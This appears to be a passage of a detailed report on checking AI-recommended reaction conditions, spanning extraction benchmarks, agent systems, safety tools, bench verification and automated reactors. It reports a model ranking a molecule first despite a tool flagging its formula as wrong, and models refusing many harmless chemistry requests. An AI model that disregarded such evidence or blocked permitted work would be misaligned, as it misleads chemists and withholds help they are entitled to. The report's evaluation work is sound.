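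The gains in accuracy are small. (In *RxnOptBench*, precedents from the same reaction helped more, though only with single conditions.) The visible precedent may help the chemist more than the extra point of accuracy. For a Suzuki coupling, HiRes returned a closely related one that used the palladium catalyst Pd(dppf)Cl₂, potassium carbonate, and a mixture of dioxane and water. A chemist can compare the two molecules and judge whether the same catalyst is likely to work with the new one. Sathyanarayana and colleagues didn't test whether chemists who see precedents choose better conditions, and they want qualified chemists to check the recommendations.

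HiRes doesn't output a temperature or a time. To get those, the chemist or the assistant has to read the precedent's procedure.

### Reading a recipe instead of recalling one

When an assistant reads a recipe, the text gives the right temperature. Reading should therefore be more reliable than recall, and researchers have tested reading separately.

Much of the early work concerned metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic linkers. According to ACS Axial, a news site of the American Chemical Society, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used ChatGPT to extract more than 26,000 synthesis parameters for about 800 MOFs from papers. A conventional statistical model trained on these parameters predicted with over 87% accuracy whether a MOF would crystallise.

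A later Berkeley study compared three models from 2024. Shi, Rampal and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of LLMs in extracting synthesis conditions and generating Q&A datasets*, gave the models 50 papers describing 115 products and had people check the extracted conditions for each product:

| | All details correct | All details included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 83.5% |
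| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | 67.8% |

Claude scored lower for correctness mostly because it skipped some products. More than 96% of the products it extracted were correct. These results are far better than any model has achieved by recalling conditions, and newer models probably extract data even more accurately.

In the remaining errors, Shi and colleagues found that the models often lost or misread amounts, temperatures and concentrations but rarely got the name of a chemical wrong. They suggest this is because a name typically appears once in a synthesis description, while similar numbers appear in several places and get mixed up. For example, Gemini read "DMF–H2O mixture (v/v 1/1, 1 mL)" as 1 mL of each liquid, which doubles the volume.

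*Crucible* allows a comparison of reading and recommending in newer models because it draws both tasks from the same database. Fourteen models scored between 63% and 72% at turning written patent procedures into structured protocols, but between 25% and 45% at recommending the chemicals and temperature, even with ten tries per reaction. The gap in scores somewhat overstates the difference, since only the reading task gives partial credit. None of the 14 was a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

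A small error rate for each detail adds up over a whole recipe. The strictest standard in *RxnExBench* (2026), which tests how well models read reactions from images of tables, requires ten fields to match exactly, including the temperature and time. If a model got each field right 97% of the time, independently of the others, only 74% of its records would pass.

### How a real citation can support a wrong number

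In one of the MOF papers that Shi and colleagues used, the chemists washed the product by covering the wet powder with fresh solvent and heating the jar at 120 °C for 12 hours. An assistant could quote "120 °C for 12 h" from that paper word for word, with a working link, and still give the wrong conditions for the synthesis. Papers also give temperatures for drying, storage and measurements on the finished product.

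An assistant can also misread tables. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) includes a checklist for software that reads reaction tables, and it describes values from the wrong row as "the most damaging error". Footnotes are also a risk. Suppose a table's general footnote gives 80 °C, but footnote "b" on one row gives 60 °C. That row has a yield of 35%, and the next row, at 80 °C, has a yield of 90%. An assistant that combines the 60 °C with the 90% has reported an experiment that nobody ran, although both numbers are in the paper.

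One remedy is to require the assistant to show the passage each value came from, which makes the values easier to check and can also make extraction more accurate. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) tested this on 24 papers about breaking down PET plastic. Requiring a source passage for each record raised the F1 score, which combines the share of real records found with the share of extracted records that are right, by 0.064, to 0.780. Outside chemistry, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes asking for a quotation with every value so that a person could quickly compare it with the article.

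Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the paper, which rules out invented sources. But it would also accept "120 °C for 12 h" taken from the washing step instead of the reaction. To catch that error, someone has to read the quotation, and it has to be long enough to include the word "washed" or "dried".

### Several agents and their evidence

Another approach makes the system justify each condition before it answers. *From What to Why* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChemMAS, a system of several agents, which are copies of a language model with different tasks and tools. One agent identifies the reactive groups in the molecules, the likely by-products and the type of reaction. Software then finds matching reactions in a large collection and combines their conditions into up to 5,000 candidate sets. Four other agents compare the candidates in pairs, look up evidence,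 read each other's assessments and vote. Losing sets drop out until 50 remain, each with a written justification.

Each candidate consists of a catalyst, solvents and reagents, so ChemMAS doesn't have to justify a temperature or time. It does well on the chemicals. Its first choice of catalyst had an average similarity of 78.1% to the recorded one, compared with 63.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.7% for GPT-5. When Yang and colleagues removed the steps in which agents look up evidence, ChemMAS's score fell to 62.4%.

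Similarity here means the share of structural features two molecules have in common, which is a lenient standard when temperature matters. Diethyl ether boils at about 35 °C and dibutyl ether at about 142 °C, although both contain the same kinds of parts.

The justifications are harder to assess. A language model acting as judge gave them 92.8 out of 100, well above those of the general models, but this score can't establish that the stated reasons are why the system made its choices. Yang and colleagues also compared the opening analysis with experts' labels and found that it correctly identified the main reactive group 95.8% of the time, the by-product 90.2% and the reaction type 92.5%. If those errors are independent, the opening analysis contains at least one mistake for about one reaction in five, and the agents then base their arguments on it. The four voting agents are also the same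 trained model in different roles, so they may make the same mistakes, much as the models did when researchers averaged their furnace temperatures.

Agents can also review finished plans. In *ChemTriage*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could tell if a laboratory was ready to run a published synthesis. They wrote 102 cases based on 34 papers, changing one laboratory record at a time so that it supported the plan, left out a necessary fact or contradicted the paper. The models had to approve each plan, ask a person for more information or reject it.

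A single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer approved only 5 of 32 sound plans. A committee of specialist agents approved more of the sound plans but also many unsound ones. In one case, the paper required 110 °C for 48 hours, but the plan specified 90 °C for 24 hours and less of each reagent. The agent responsible for the committee's verdict rejected the plan, but the surrounding program approved it. The program discarded any objection that the agents hadn't linked to a record in the required format, and it approved plans by default when no objections were left.

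With the activation energy from the earlier examples, 80 kJ/mol, the reaction would run about four times slower at 90 °C than at 110 °C. If the published recipe reaches 95% conversion, running the reaction for half the time at 90 °C would give about 31%, even before accounting for the missing reagents.

Zhang and colleagues designed a third reviewer, ChemTriage, to avoid both problems. It lists each requirement, links it to the record that supports it, and stops as soon as it finds an explicit requirement that the records don't meet. ChemTriage approved 5 of the 55 plans it should have stopped, compared with 17 for the committee. It also approved 12 of the 32 sound plans that the single reviewer had mostly held back, but unnecessarily delayed the other 20. In one of its mistakes, it approved a high-pressure experiment although the records showed only that a suitable vessel was available,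 not that anyone would set it to the required temperature and pressure.

The models were much better at checking one number at a time. When asked only whether a particular quantity met the requirement, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 60 times out of 64, and a cheaper version was right 63 times. An assistant could use this check to catch a temperature it had copied wrongly. But the check needs a published procedure to compare with, and it can't detect errors in that procedure.

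### Databases, safety tools and specialised predictors

ChemCrow, a 2023 system, shows what external tools can and can't check. Bran and colleagues built it by connecting GPT-4 to 17 tools, and expert chemists preferred it to GPT-4 alone. The model writes a tool's name and an input, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Three of the tools deal with safety. One compares a molecule with official lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients, and ChemCrow stops if it finds a match. Another checks whether the molecule is classified as an explosive. The third summarises the hazards listed in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. If PubChem has no information, GPT-4 is allowed to fill the gap from its training as long as it discloses this, so this safety check can still depend on the model's unaided recall.

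All three tools take only a molecule as input, not a temperature or time. For diethyl ether at 120 °C in a sealed vessel, the weapons and explosives checks would find nothing. The summary would probably warn that ether is highly flammable, but it would give the same warning at 20 °C. Retrieval also didn't help much with spotting hazards in LabSafety Bench.

ChemCrow gets its reaction conditions from IBM software that plans a synthesis and writes out the steps, which GPT-4 then rewrites in ordinary language. A current assistant could similarly call QUARC, another specialised predictor, but QUARC's temperatures have an average error of about 18 °C and it does not predict reaction times.

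There is a good case for having a separate statistical model, rather than the assistant, predict whether a reaction will work. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) gave language models the catalyst, solvent, temperature and duration of 640 unpublished reactions that their company had run, and asked them to predict whether each had worked. A simple statistical model trained on the company's own data beat every language model on all eight types of reaction, with one exception (Claude Opus 5 on Buchwald–Hartwig couplings). The statistical model had an advantage because its training data came from the same laboratory. The language models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and giving them more time to reason didn't improve their answers appreciably. Asking an assistant "will this work at 80 °C?" is therefore a weak check on its own recommendation, especially as most of the models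 were too optimistic.

An assistant can also get a correct result from a tool and then disregard it. In one of *Crucible*'s tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked a proposed molecule first even though a tool had reported that its formula was wrong, and placed it ahead of a molecule with the right formula. Similarly, a model that had already chosen 25 °C could keep that answer after a predictor returned 80 °C. Developers can guard against this by showing the tool's result beside the model's answer, so that the user sees any disagreement.

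### Ranges instead of single values

A range such as 70–90 °C shows the user how precise the answer is, which a bare "80 °C" doesn't. Its usefulness depends on how well it is calibrated, and models' ranges for other quantities have tended to be too narrow.

Separate ranges for temperature and time can also mislead. In the earlier dioxane example, 70 °C for 35 hours, 80 °C for 16 hours and 90 °C for just under 8 hours all give 95% conversion. An assistant that turned these into two separate ranges would recommend 70–90 °C and 8–35 hours. A chemist who chose 70 °C and 8 hours from those ranges would get 49% conversion. It would be better for the assistant to list each temperature with its matching time.

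A good temperature range tells the user where the reaction works but may not show where it becomes dangerous. If a second reaction starts just above that range, the user also needs a maximum safe temperature, which has to come from a thermal measurement.

Nobody appears to have tested whether ranges lead chemists to better decisions. The closest evidence is from *Crucible*, where models could submit up to ten ranked sets of conditions. In 45.3% of cases, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, submitted at least one set with all the recorded chemicals and a temperature within 10 °C of the recorded one, but a user would still have to choose among the sets.

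### Rule-based alarms

Ordinary software can catch some simple errors. A program can take the solvent and temperature from the model's answer, look up the solvent's boiling point in a table, and warn the user if the temperature is higher and the answer doesn't call for a sealed vessel. It would flag 120 °C in dioxane or ether every time, regardless of the model's confidence. If the table also listed freezing points, the program could flag 0 °C in DMSO, a common solvent that freezes at about 18 °C.

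Tharwani and colleagues recommend similar controls, such as screening for incompatible chemicals and setting limits in the hardware. They argue that safety can't depend solely on one generative model approving another. A table of boiling points has the advantage of being independent of the model's errors.

The rule has clear limits, though:

- It misses every temperature that is too low. The 25 °C answer to the dioxane recipe would pass, and so would the slow addition at 0 °C that let unreacted reagent build up.
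- Mixtures can boil below either of their ingredients. Dioxane boils at 101 °C and water at 100 °C, but a mixture of the two can boil at about 88 °C, so a program that looks up each solvent separately would accept 95 °C.
- "Reflux" and "room temperature" aren't numbers, so the program needs a way to interpret them.
- Chemists sometimes heat a solvent above its boiling point on purpose, in equipment made for it, and frequent false alarms would teach them to ignore the program.

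A stronger rule would use the highest temperature the mixture could reach if the cooling failed, and it could flag the slow addition at 0 °C. But calculating that temperature requires the heat of reaction and the reaction rate, and a chat assistant seldom has either.

Developers also have to decide what the program does when information is missing. If the answer doesn't name a solvent, the program can't look up a boiling point, and a user could mistake the lack of a warning for approval. The committee that approved 90 °C instead of 110 °C failed in a similar way. When Zhang and colleagues changed that committee's program to keep the objections, it wrongly approved one of six unsound plans, down from three, but it held back three of four sound plans, up from one.

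No one seems to have published a measurement of how many bad temperatures a boiling-point alarm would catch. The test would be fairly easy to run, since it needs only a set of model answers and a table of boiling points.

### One query through the whole chain

Suppose a chemist asks an assistant for the temperature and time of a Suzuki coupling in dioxane and water, like the one in the HiRes example. The best precedent is a paper that describes heating the mixture at 80 °C for 16 hours, then drying the product at 60 °C for 12 hours. The assistant mistakes the drying conditions for the reaction conditions and answers "60 °C, 12 h" with a link to the right paper. Under the earlier assumptions about the reaction, running it at 60 °C for 12 hours would give about 35% conversion.

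The agents in a system like ChemMAS would check the catalyst, solvent and base and raise no objection, because the evidence for all three is good. ChemCrow's safety tools would look up the molecules and find no weapons or explosives. The boiling-point alarm would not go off, because 60 °C is well below 88 °C. A specialised predictor might give 80 °C, but the 20 °C difference is close to its average error, so it would be only weak evidence of a mistake. The chemist would find the mistake only by reading the passage around the number, where the word "dried" shows that 60 °C was a drying temperature.

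Other mistakes would trigger different checks. The assistant might skip the search and recall 120 °C, or it might find the right sentence but drop a digit and give 6 hours instead of 16, which would result in about 68% conversion:

| | 60 °C, 12 h (drying step) | 120 °C, 16 h (recalled) | 80 °C, 6 h (dropped digit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the precedent's procedure | catches it | catches it | catches it |
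| Agents debating the chemicals | miss it | miss it | miss it |
| Safety lookups for each molecule | miss it | miss it | miss it |
| Specialised predictor of temperature | unclear | probably catches it | misses it |
| Boiling-point alarm | misses it | catches it | misses it |

None of the automatic checks in the table catches the wrong time. A program that compared the answer with the quoted procedure, as GPT-5.6 did with single quantities, would probably catch the dropped digit. It could miss the error involving the drying step if it took its reference value from the same wrong sentence. None of these checks would reliably reveal that the precedent itself was wrong or unsuitable for the new molecule.

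### Refusals and blanket warnings

An assistant can avoid recommending a wrong temperature by refusing to recommend one. If a beginner asks how to run a hazardous reaction at home, a refusal may well prevent an injury, unless the beginner asks another assistant.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues asked models how to make 50 harmless molecules, among other targets. When the molecules were written as structural codes, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost none, even for dangerous targets. Claude Fable 5 also refused some routine questions unrelated to making molecules, such as a molecule's weight or number of rings. It refused 38 of 800 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. Wang and colleagues found that passing the refused questions to Claude Opus 5 recovered much of the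 lost usefulness.

Blanket warnings hinder users less than refusals do, but they also prevent less harm. A reminder to wear goggles can save a student's eyesight whatever goes wrong in the flask. But users who see the same paragraph under every answer are likely to stop reading it, and may skip the one sentence about pressure that applies to their reaction. Putting a specific hazard next to the temperature, apart from the general advice, would make it harder to miss.

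Misuse filters mostly respond to which molecule is involved or what the request seems to be for. Neither depends on whether the assistant recommends 80 °C or 120 °C, so even a perfect filter doesn't make the temperature more accurate. Models can also recognise a risk without acting on it. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that on 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, models often identified the risk but answered anyway, with an average accuracy of about 50%.

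Tests of refusal are separate from tests of accuracy. *SafeMol* (2026) measures how often a chemistry model wrongly refuses ordinary requests for a procedure, and its judge must count any attempt as an answer, even a poor one. A model could therefore score perfectly on this measure while giving the wrong temperature every time.

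## Checks by the chemist and the laboratory

When an assistant takes "60 °C, 12 h" from the drying step of a real paper, as in the earlier example, only someone who reads the procedure will reliably find the mistake. Verification at the bench starts with that reading. The later steps involve measurements, which can also catch errors in the precedent itself. Chemists usually follow roughly this order, because the early steps are cheap and come before anyone heats a flask:

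| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find and read a primary precedent | an invented source, a drying temperature, a dropped digit | a faulty precedent |
| Read safety data sheets and reactivity references | a temperature above the solvent's boiling point, chemicals that react dangerously together | hazards that nobody has reported |
| Estimate the heat release | a reaction that could overheat if cooling failed | an unexpected second reaction |
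| Assess the risk | unsuitable equipment, an unattended run | a hazard nobody thought of |
| Run a small trial | conditions that give little product or the wrong one | problems that appear only in larger vessels |
| Follow the reaction | a duration that is too short or too long | compounds the method doesn't detect |
| Scale up in stages | cooling that can't keep up | a rare equipment failure |

### Reading before heating

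A primary precedent is the original paper or patent, rather than a database entry or an assistant's summary. The original shows which step a temperature belongs to and may contain a warning. In slides on the safety chapter of the American Chemical Society (ACS) style guide, McEwen (2019) recommends placing hazard statements close to the experimental procedure. One example is a warning of an explosion hazard with an instruction to work behind a shield, which would be missing from a database that stores only the conditions.

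Chemists can infer much less from the lack of a warning than from a warning, because the papers they use to develop procedures describe the risks poorly, as Stuart (2023) points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*.

Safety data sheets supply some of the missing information. Suppliers issue one for each chemical, with its boiling point, its flash point (the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire) and the materials to keep it away from. A chemist planning to heat diethyl ether to 120 °C would see the boiling point of 35 °C and know to expect pressure. But each sheet covers only one product, so it can't give the heat that two chemicals release when they react. Reactivity references list known dangerous combinations, and the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *ACS Committees Safety Resources* points to collections that the society's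 safety committee considers authoritative. If a limit depends on one number, that number is worth checking in a second source, since the data sheet for the Morton dye had the boiling point wrong by 230 °C.

### Estimating and measuring the heat

The chemist can roughly estimate the heat release from published values for the same type of reaction or from tabulated heats of formation, then calculate the adiabatic temperature rise (the warming if no heat escapes). For the invented reaction described earlier, the rise is 167 °C in a vessel of any size. But the total energy increases with the amount of mixture, from up to 0.3 kJ for one millilitre to up to 300 kJ for one litre, which is a good reason to make the first trial small.

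Reaction calorimetry replaces the estimate with a measurement. The chemist runs the reaction in a stirred vessel surrounded by a jacket of circulating liquid, and the instrument records both temperatures. Heat flows from the mixture to the jacket at a rate of

q = UA(T(mixture) − T(jacket))

where A is the area of the wall in contact with the mixture and U measures how easily heat passes through it. The operator finds UA beforehand by switching on a small electric heater of known power. Adding up q over the whole run, with corrections for any change in the mixture's own temperature and for cold reagent going in, gives the total heat.

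The timing of the heat is just as useful. Suppose the chemist runs 100 millilitres of the invented reaction, which gives off 30 kJ in total, and adds one reagent slowly. At 40 °C, where only 10% of the reagent is unreacted when the addition ends, the calorimeter will have recorded about 27 kJ by then. At 0 °C it will have recorded about 6 kJ, with 24 kJ still to come from unreacted reagent in the vessel. A single run at 0 °C would therefore show that an assistant's advice to "keep it cold for safety" was wrong for this reaction.

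A thermometer in the flask gives a crude check for reagent build-up. If the mixture stays warmer than the bath long after the addition stops, reagent has built up. But a slow reaction may release heat too gradually for the thermometer to detect, so a steady reading doesn't rule out a build-up.

Reaction calorimetry measures the reaction only at the temperatures the chemist chose. To look for a second reaction at higher temperatures, chemists use differential scanning calorimetry, which heats a few milligrams in a sealed container at a steady rate and records any heat given off. A scan of the T2 mixture could have continued well past 193 °C, where the chemist's experiments stopped, with very little material at risk. The temperature at which a scan first shows heat isn't a safe operating limit, because slow decomposition can start well below it.

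### Risk assessment, small trials and scaling up

A risk assessment considers the chemistry together with the people and equipment. *American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories* (2013) summarises guidance that the ACS wrote at the request of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Under this guidance, chemists should define the scope of the work, look for hazards in every step and judge how likely each one is. A model's answer of "120 °C, 16 h" for a reaction in dioxane may be chemically reasonable but still fail the assessment because the laboratory has no suitable pressure vessel or nobody will be there overnight.

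If the plan passes, the chemist runs it on a small scale and then increases the size in stages. Each tenfold increase in volume, with the shape unchanged, leaves about 2.2 times less cooling surface per litre. Suppose a 10-millilitre trial runs 2 °C warmer than its bath. If heat release per litre and heat transfer through the wall stay the same, the mixture will run about 4 °C warmer than the bath at 100 millilitres, 9 °C at one litre and 20 °C at 10 litres. In practice the gap will grow faster, because a warmer mixture reacts faster. A chemist who measures the temperature inside the mixture at every stage can notice the growing gap by one litre, before running the reaction at 10 litres.

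### Why a recommended time is only a first guess

Following a reaction means measuring its progress while it runs, usually by taking small samples. Thin-layer chromatography shows roughly how far the reaction has gone, and takes only minutes. High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) pumps the sample through a packed column that separates the compounds, and a detector records a peak for each. The area of a peak grows with the amount of the compound, so a series of samples gives a curve of the reaction's progress over time.

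Suppose a chemist accepts "60 °C, 12 h" for the dioxane reaction and takes a sample after 4 hours. Under the earlier assumptions, conversion is about 14%. The same first-order calculation gives a rate constant of about 0.038 per hour and a time of about 80 hours to reach 95%. The chemist learns that 12 hours is far too short 8 hours before the planned end. Warming the flask would speed up the reaction, but the new temperature needs the same safety checks as the old one.

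Sampling also catches the opposite mistake. In the earlier example at 35 °C, the starting material reacts with a rate constant k₁ of 0.75 per hour. Suppose the product then decomposes at a tenth of that rate, so that k₂ is 0.075. The fraction present as product after time t is

k₁ / (k₁ − k₂) × (exp(−k₂t) − exp(−k₁t))

The reaction's yield peaks at 77% after about 3.4 hours and falls to 33% after 16. A chemist who left it overnight on a model's advice would lose more than half the product, even at the right temperature.

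A recommended duration is most useful for deciding when to take samples. *Leveraging GPT-4 to transform chemistry from paper to practice* (Zhang, Guy and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 used a published procedure to work out a schedule for a Curtius rearrangement, a reaction that turns an acyl azide into an isocyanate. The chemists waited until the HPLC signal they were following had levelled off, and added the final reagent at 31 hours.

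The same experiment shows why one analytical method may not be enough. HPLC showed the azide intermediate separately, which the published NMR monitoring had not, but it didn't detect the final product, so the team had to confirm that by NMR.

A conversion curve that levels off doesn't always mean the reaction has finished. If conversion stops at 60%, the catalyst may have deactivated or the reaction may have reached equilibrium, and waiting longer won't help. Sealed vessels are awkward to sample because the chemist has to cool and open them. Chemists often run the reaction in several identical small vials instead and stop each one at a different time.

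### What a beginner can't check alone

Students can compare a temperature with the original procedure, look up a boiling point and run a thin-layer plate. They will find it much harder to judge whether a procedure for a bromide will suit a chloride, or whether a new spot on the plate is the product. They may also not notice that a paper has left out an obvious precaution.

In the UK, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health (COSHH) regulations require employers to assess the risks of hazardous substances. The University of Edinburgh lists the steps, which include choosing precautions, training the people who do the work and planning for emergencies. According to the University of Bath's *Using hazardous substances safely*, the assessment needs a "competent person" with adequate knowledge, training and expertise, including an understanding of why control measures can fail. A beginner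 using a chatbot doesn't meet that requirement, even if the chatbot's answer is good.

The University of Kentucky's *Laboratory-Specific Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2025) makes supervisors responsible for certifying that their staff know the hazards and the controls. At the University of Manchester, the LightForm research group's handbook, *Safety in Laboratories and Workshops*, forbids any work until someone has completed a risk or COSHH assessment.

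A beginner should ask an experienced chemist to check the plan for any reaction that has no close precedent, needs a sealed vessel, gives off gas or a lot of heat, or could produce something explosive. They should also ask for a check before the first unattended run and before any increase in scale.

Supervision helps only if the supervisor discusses the hazards. In Flinn Scientific's *Keeping An Eye On AI*, the chemist Mike Marvel describes making an explosive compound as an undergraduate at his faculty adviser's request. They never talked about safety, and he was hospitalized when the solid detonated as he took it off the filter. Marvel later asked ChatGPT how to make the compound and found its first answer alarming. Later answers to the same question were more cautious.

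### What official and professional bodies advise

A brief search in late 2026 found no official rules specifically about taking reaction temperatures or times from a language model. The available guidance covers AI at work in general or the use of AI to write safety documents.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. Its policy on AI, which the trade site HSE Network (2026) dates to January 2026, states that existing law requires a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety at work. The policy doesn't mention laboratories. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. It is also studying how people in high-hazard industries perform when they hand some of their thinking to AI. In March 2026, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete a survey for the study.

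Companies already use AI for safety paperwork. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of industrial AI use, and about a quarter involved generating health and safety documents. They suggest that drafting risk assessments, method statements and COSHH forms could explain this share. Many of the examples came from volunteers who answered a survey advertised mainly on LinkedIn, so the share isn't an estimate for industry as a whole. One contributor reported that GPT-4 wrote safety documents with over 90% accuracy, but the contributor listed no method of assurance. That company had managers review the documents and did not use the model for high-risk operations.

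Professional bodies in the United States accept AI as a drafting tool, provided that an expert checks the draft. AIHA's *Using AI to Enhance OEHS* (5 September 2025), written for occupational health and safety professionals, recommends using AI alongside human expertise, not as a replacement. It holds practitioners responsible for anything they communicate and says that "The AI did it" will never be an acceptable excuse. The ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *The AI-Augmented Safety Professional* (2026) advertised a workshop on 9 July 2026 that included drafting standard operating procedures with AI and then verifying them. This course notice is not ACS policy, and Lab Manager points out that the ACS doesn't regulate laboratories.

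The advice has changed little since ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022, a few weeks after its release, Stuart (2022) told the ACS division's mailing list in *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety* that a well-informed chatbot could be a starting point for a risk assessment, but it would always need professional judgement. *Lab Safety in the Age of AI* (Schroeder, 2024), a session hosted by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covered both the uses and the limits of language models in laboratory safety.

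The search found no statement from the Royal Society of Chemistry on AI and laboratory procedures. The society's education site recommends model risk assessments, and one of its managers co-wrote Lab Innovations' *AI Reality Check* (2025), a report on AI in UK laboratories. The Royal Society, a separate body covering all the sciences, has addressed AI in research more broadly. In *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), its vice president Alison Noble compares AI to a scientific peer whose insights other researchers would expect to be able to verify.

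CLEAPSS is the main adviser on practical science for British schools, and its guidance forms the basis of their model risk assessments. The spring 2024 issue of its magazine, *The Artificial Intelligence Issue*, warns that answers invented by AI can mislead users, but it covers design and technology, food and art. The search found nothing from CLEAPSS about AI for science practicals, though members may have access to more.

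CLEAPSS's general advice in *How to do a risk assessment* is to treat a risk assessment as part of planning the lesson, not as a form to fill in. Its *Risk assessment concept cartoons model answers* (2017) says that only model assessments can exist in advance and that the teacher has to adapt them to the class. On this view, a chatbot could fill in the form well without anyone having assessed the risk.

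*Guidance and support for the use of AI in science*, from the exam board OCR, describes some generative AI as "very good" at writing risk assessments for a practical method. OCR's concern is that students could submit such text as their own work, and a risk assessment that earns marks may still not be good enough to protect a class.

*Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a test in which chemical engineering staff asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment for an experiment with hydrochloric acid. ChatGPT wrote one for a secondary school laboratory. The staff had given it no context, so the mistake was partly theirs, and a fuller request would probably have produced a better assessment. Jessica Fitzgibbon, the department's safety manager, also objects that a model can't assess research that nobody has done before. That is too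 strong as a general claim, because new experiments often involve familiar hazards such as pressure or flammable vapour, but it is fair for the hardest cases, where the hazard comes from the new chemistry.

Generic advice can be wrong even for ordinary chemicals. In *Student Question of the Week*, a teacher's blog, Maurer warns about glove recommendations that don't account for the solvent. Nitrile gloves, for instance, protect poorly against dichloromethane. The warning draws on *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Act as Virtual Safety Officers?*, a 2025 study in an ACS journal, but Maurer adds that models have improved a great deal since that study.

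### When the number goes straight to a heater

In an automated laboratory, software can pass a temperature from a model to a reactor without anyone reading it. The GPT-4 system that ran the Curtius rearrangement comes close to doing this. It uses the ordinary ChatGPT website and a commercial laboratory reactor, the Mettler Toledo EasyMax. Given an initial prompt, GPT-4 turns a published procedure into numbered steps with exact amounts. After a follow-up prompt, it writes those steps as a script of operations, such as heat, stir, add and wait, which the reactor's software can import.

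Zhang and colleagues ran the unmodified scripts for three published reactions, and each reaction gave the intended product. The software displayed the operations before the run and prompted the chemist to add the reagents by hand, so people still took part. GPT-4 was also copying temperatures from published procedures, which is easier than recommending them.

GPT-4's errors differed greatly in how easy they were to notice. If a script had a formatting mistake, the reactor's software usually rejected it with an error message, which GPT-4 could then use to correct it. A wrong number caused no error message. In ten conversations about a longer procedure, GPT-4 got the molecular weight of one compound wrong every time, so it calculated the wrong mass even though it used the correct equation. That procedure needed 18 operations, including four temperature changes, and GPT-4 sometimes left out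 several steps. The software could still accept a script with a missing cooling step. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the software still wouldn't detect a wrong temperature in a valid script.

The most dependable safeguard is a temperature limit that the script can't change. A separate thermostat with its own sensor can cut the power to the heater at a fixed temperature, even if the main software has crashed. For the dioxane recipe at 80 °C, a cut-off at 90 °C would stop the heater if a script set it to 120 °C.

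An upper limit doesn't help with a temperature that is too low. For the slow addition at 40 °C, the laboratory could also set a lower limit, such as 35 °C, and have the controller stop the pump whenever the mixture is colder. The pump would then not add the reagent if a script set the temperature to 0 °C. Stopping the pump also matters when the mixture is too hot. Switching off the heater doesn't stop a reaction that is heating itself, but adding no more reagent limits how much more heat it can release. People have to choose all of these limits, and if they take them from the same model that wrote the script, the limits may contain the same error.

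Human approval is another safeguard, which companies in the survey by Chambers and colleagues reported requiring for safety-critical outputs. They also reported that it can fail when people come to rely on the system, or when they see so many warnings that they ignore the important ones. Approval is likely to work better if the screen shows the temperature next to the sentence it came from. The manual additions in the EasyMax experiments gave the chemist several chances to stop the run, and a laboratory that used pumps instead would lose those chances. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes adapting traditional risk assessment methods to autonomous systems of this kind, though the slides give the presenter's views and not necessarily HSE's.

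Cameras could monitor a laboratory when nobody is there. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,207 artificial images of laboratory scenes, made from scenarios in LabSafety Bench. The models detected hazards well from a written list of the objects and their arrangement, but much less well from the image alone. One small model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had an F1 score of 0.72 with the list and 0 with only the image. Its score with the list fell to 0.54 when the list didn't state which objects were flammable or breakable.

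Training two newer models to write out such a list before judging the scene nearly doubled their scores, and roughly tripled them on a small set of real images. Cameras may therefore become useful for noticing spills or missing goggles, but they are poor at catching a wrong temperature, because a flask at 120 °C can look just like one at 80 °C. A thermometer in the mixture costs less than a camera and gives an earlier warning.

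### What checking costs

The usual objection to these checks is that they take time, which people use the model to save. Stuart's 2023 slides list the time needed as the main drawback of one method for scoring laboratory risks. According to Pekel (2025), whose team built a language-model system to copy data from safety data sheets, copying by hand is slow enough to delay risk assessments or make them inadequate. AI can therefore make some of the checks faster, as long as someone looks at the values that matter.

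How much checking is worthwhile depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose that reading the precedent and the data sheets takes half an hour, and that a failed reaction wastes an 8-hour day (invented figures). The reading pays for itself if it prevents a failure at least once in 16 reactions:

0.5 / 8 = 6.25%

That is a modest standard, given that even procedures submitted to Organic Syntheses failed 7.5% of the time, although reading alone wouldn't have caught all of those failures. If a failure wastes only half an hour, because the trial uses a few milligrams of cheap material, half an hour of reading would have to prevent a failure every time to break even. A chemist who cares only about yield would then do better to run the trial.

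This calculation doesn't apply to the risk of injury. A quick trial is a sensible way to test a temperature only after the chemist has ruled out serious hazards, so the data sheets and the risk assessment come first, even for a tiny experiment. Calorimetry, by contrast, needs special equipment and often a day or more of work. That is hard to justify for a 5-millilitre flask of a familiar reaction, but easy to justify if it could prevent the loss of a 10-litre reactor.

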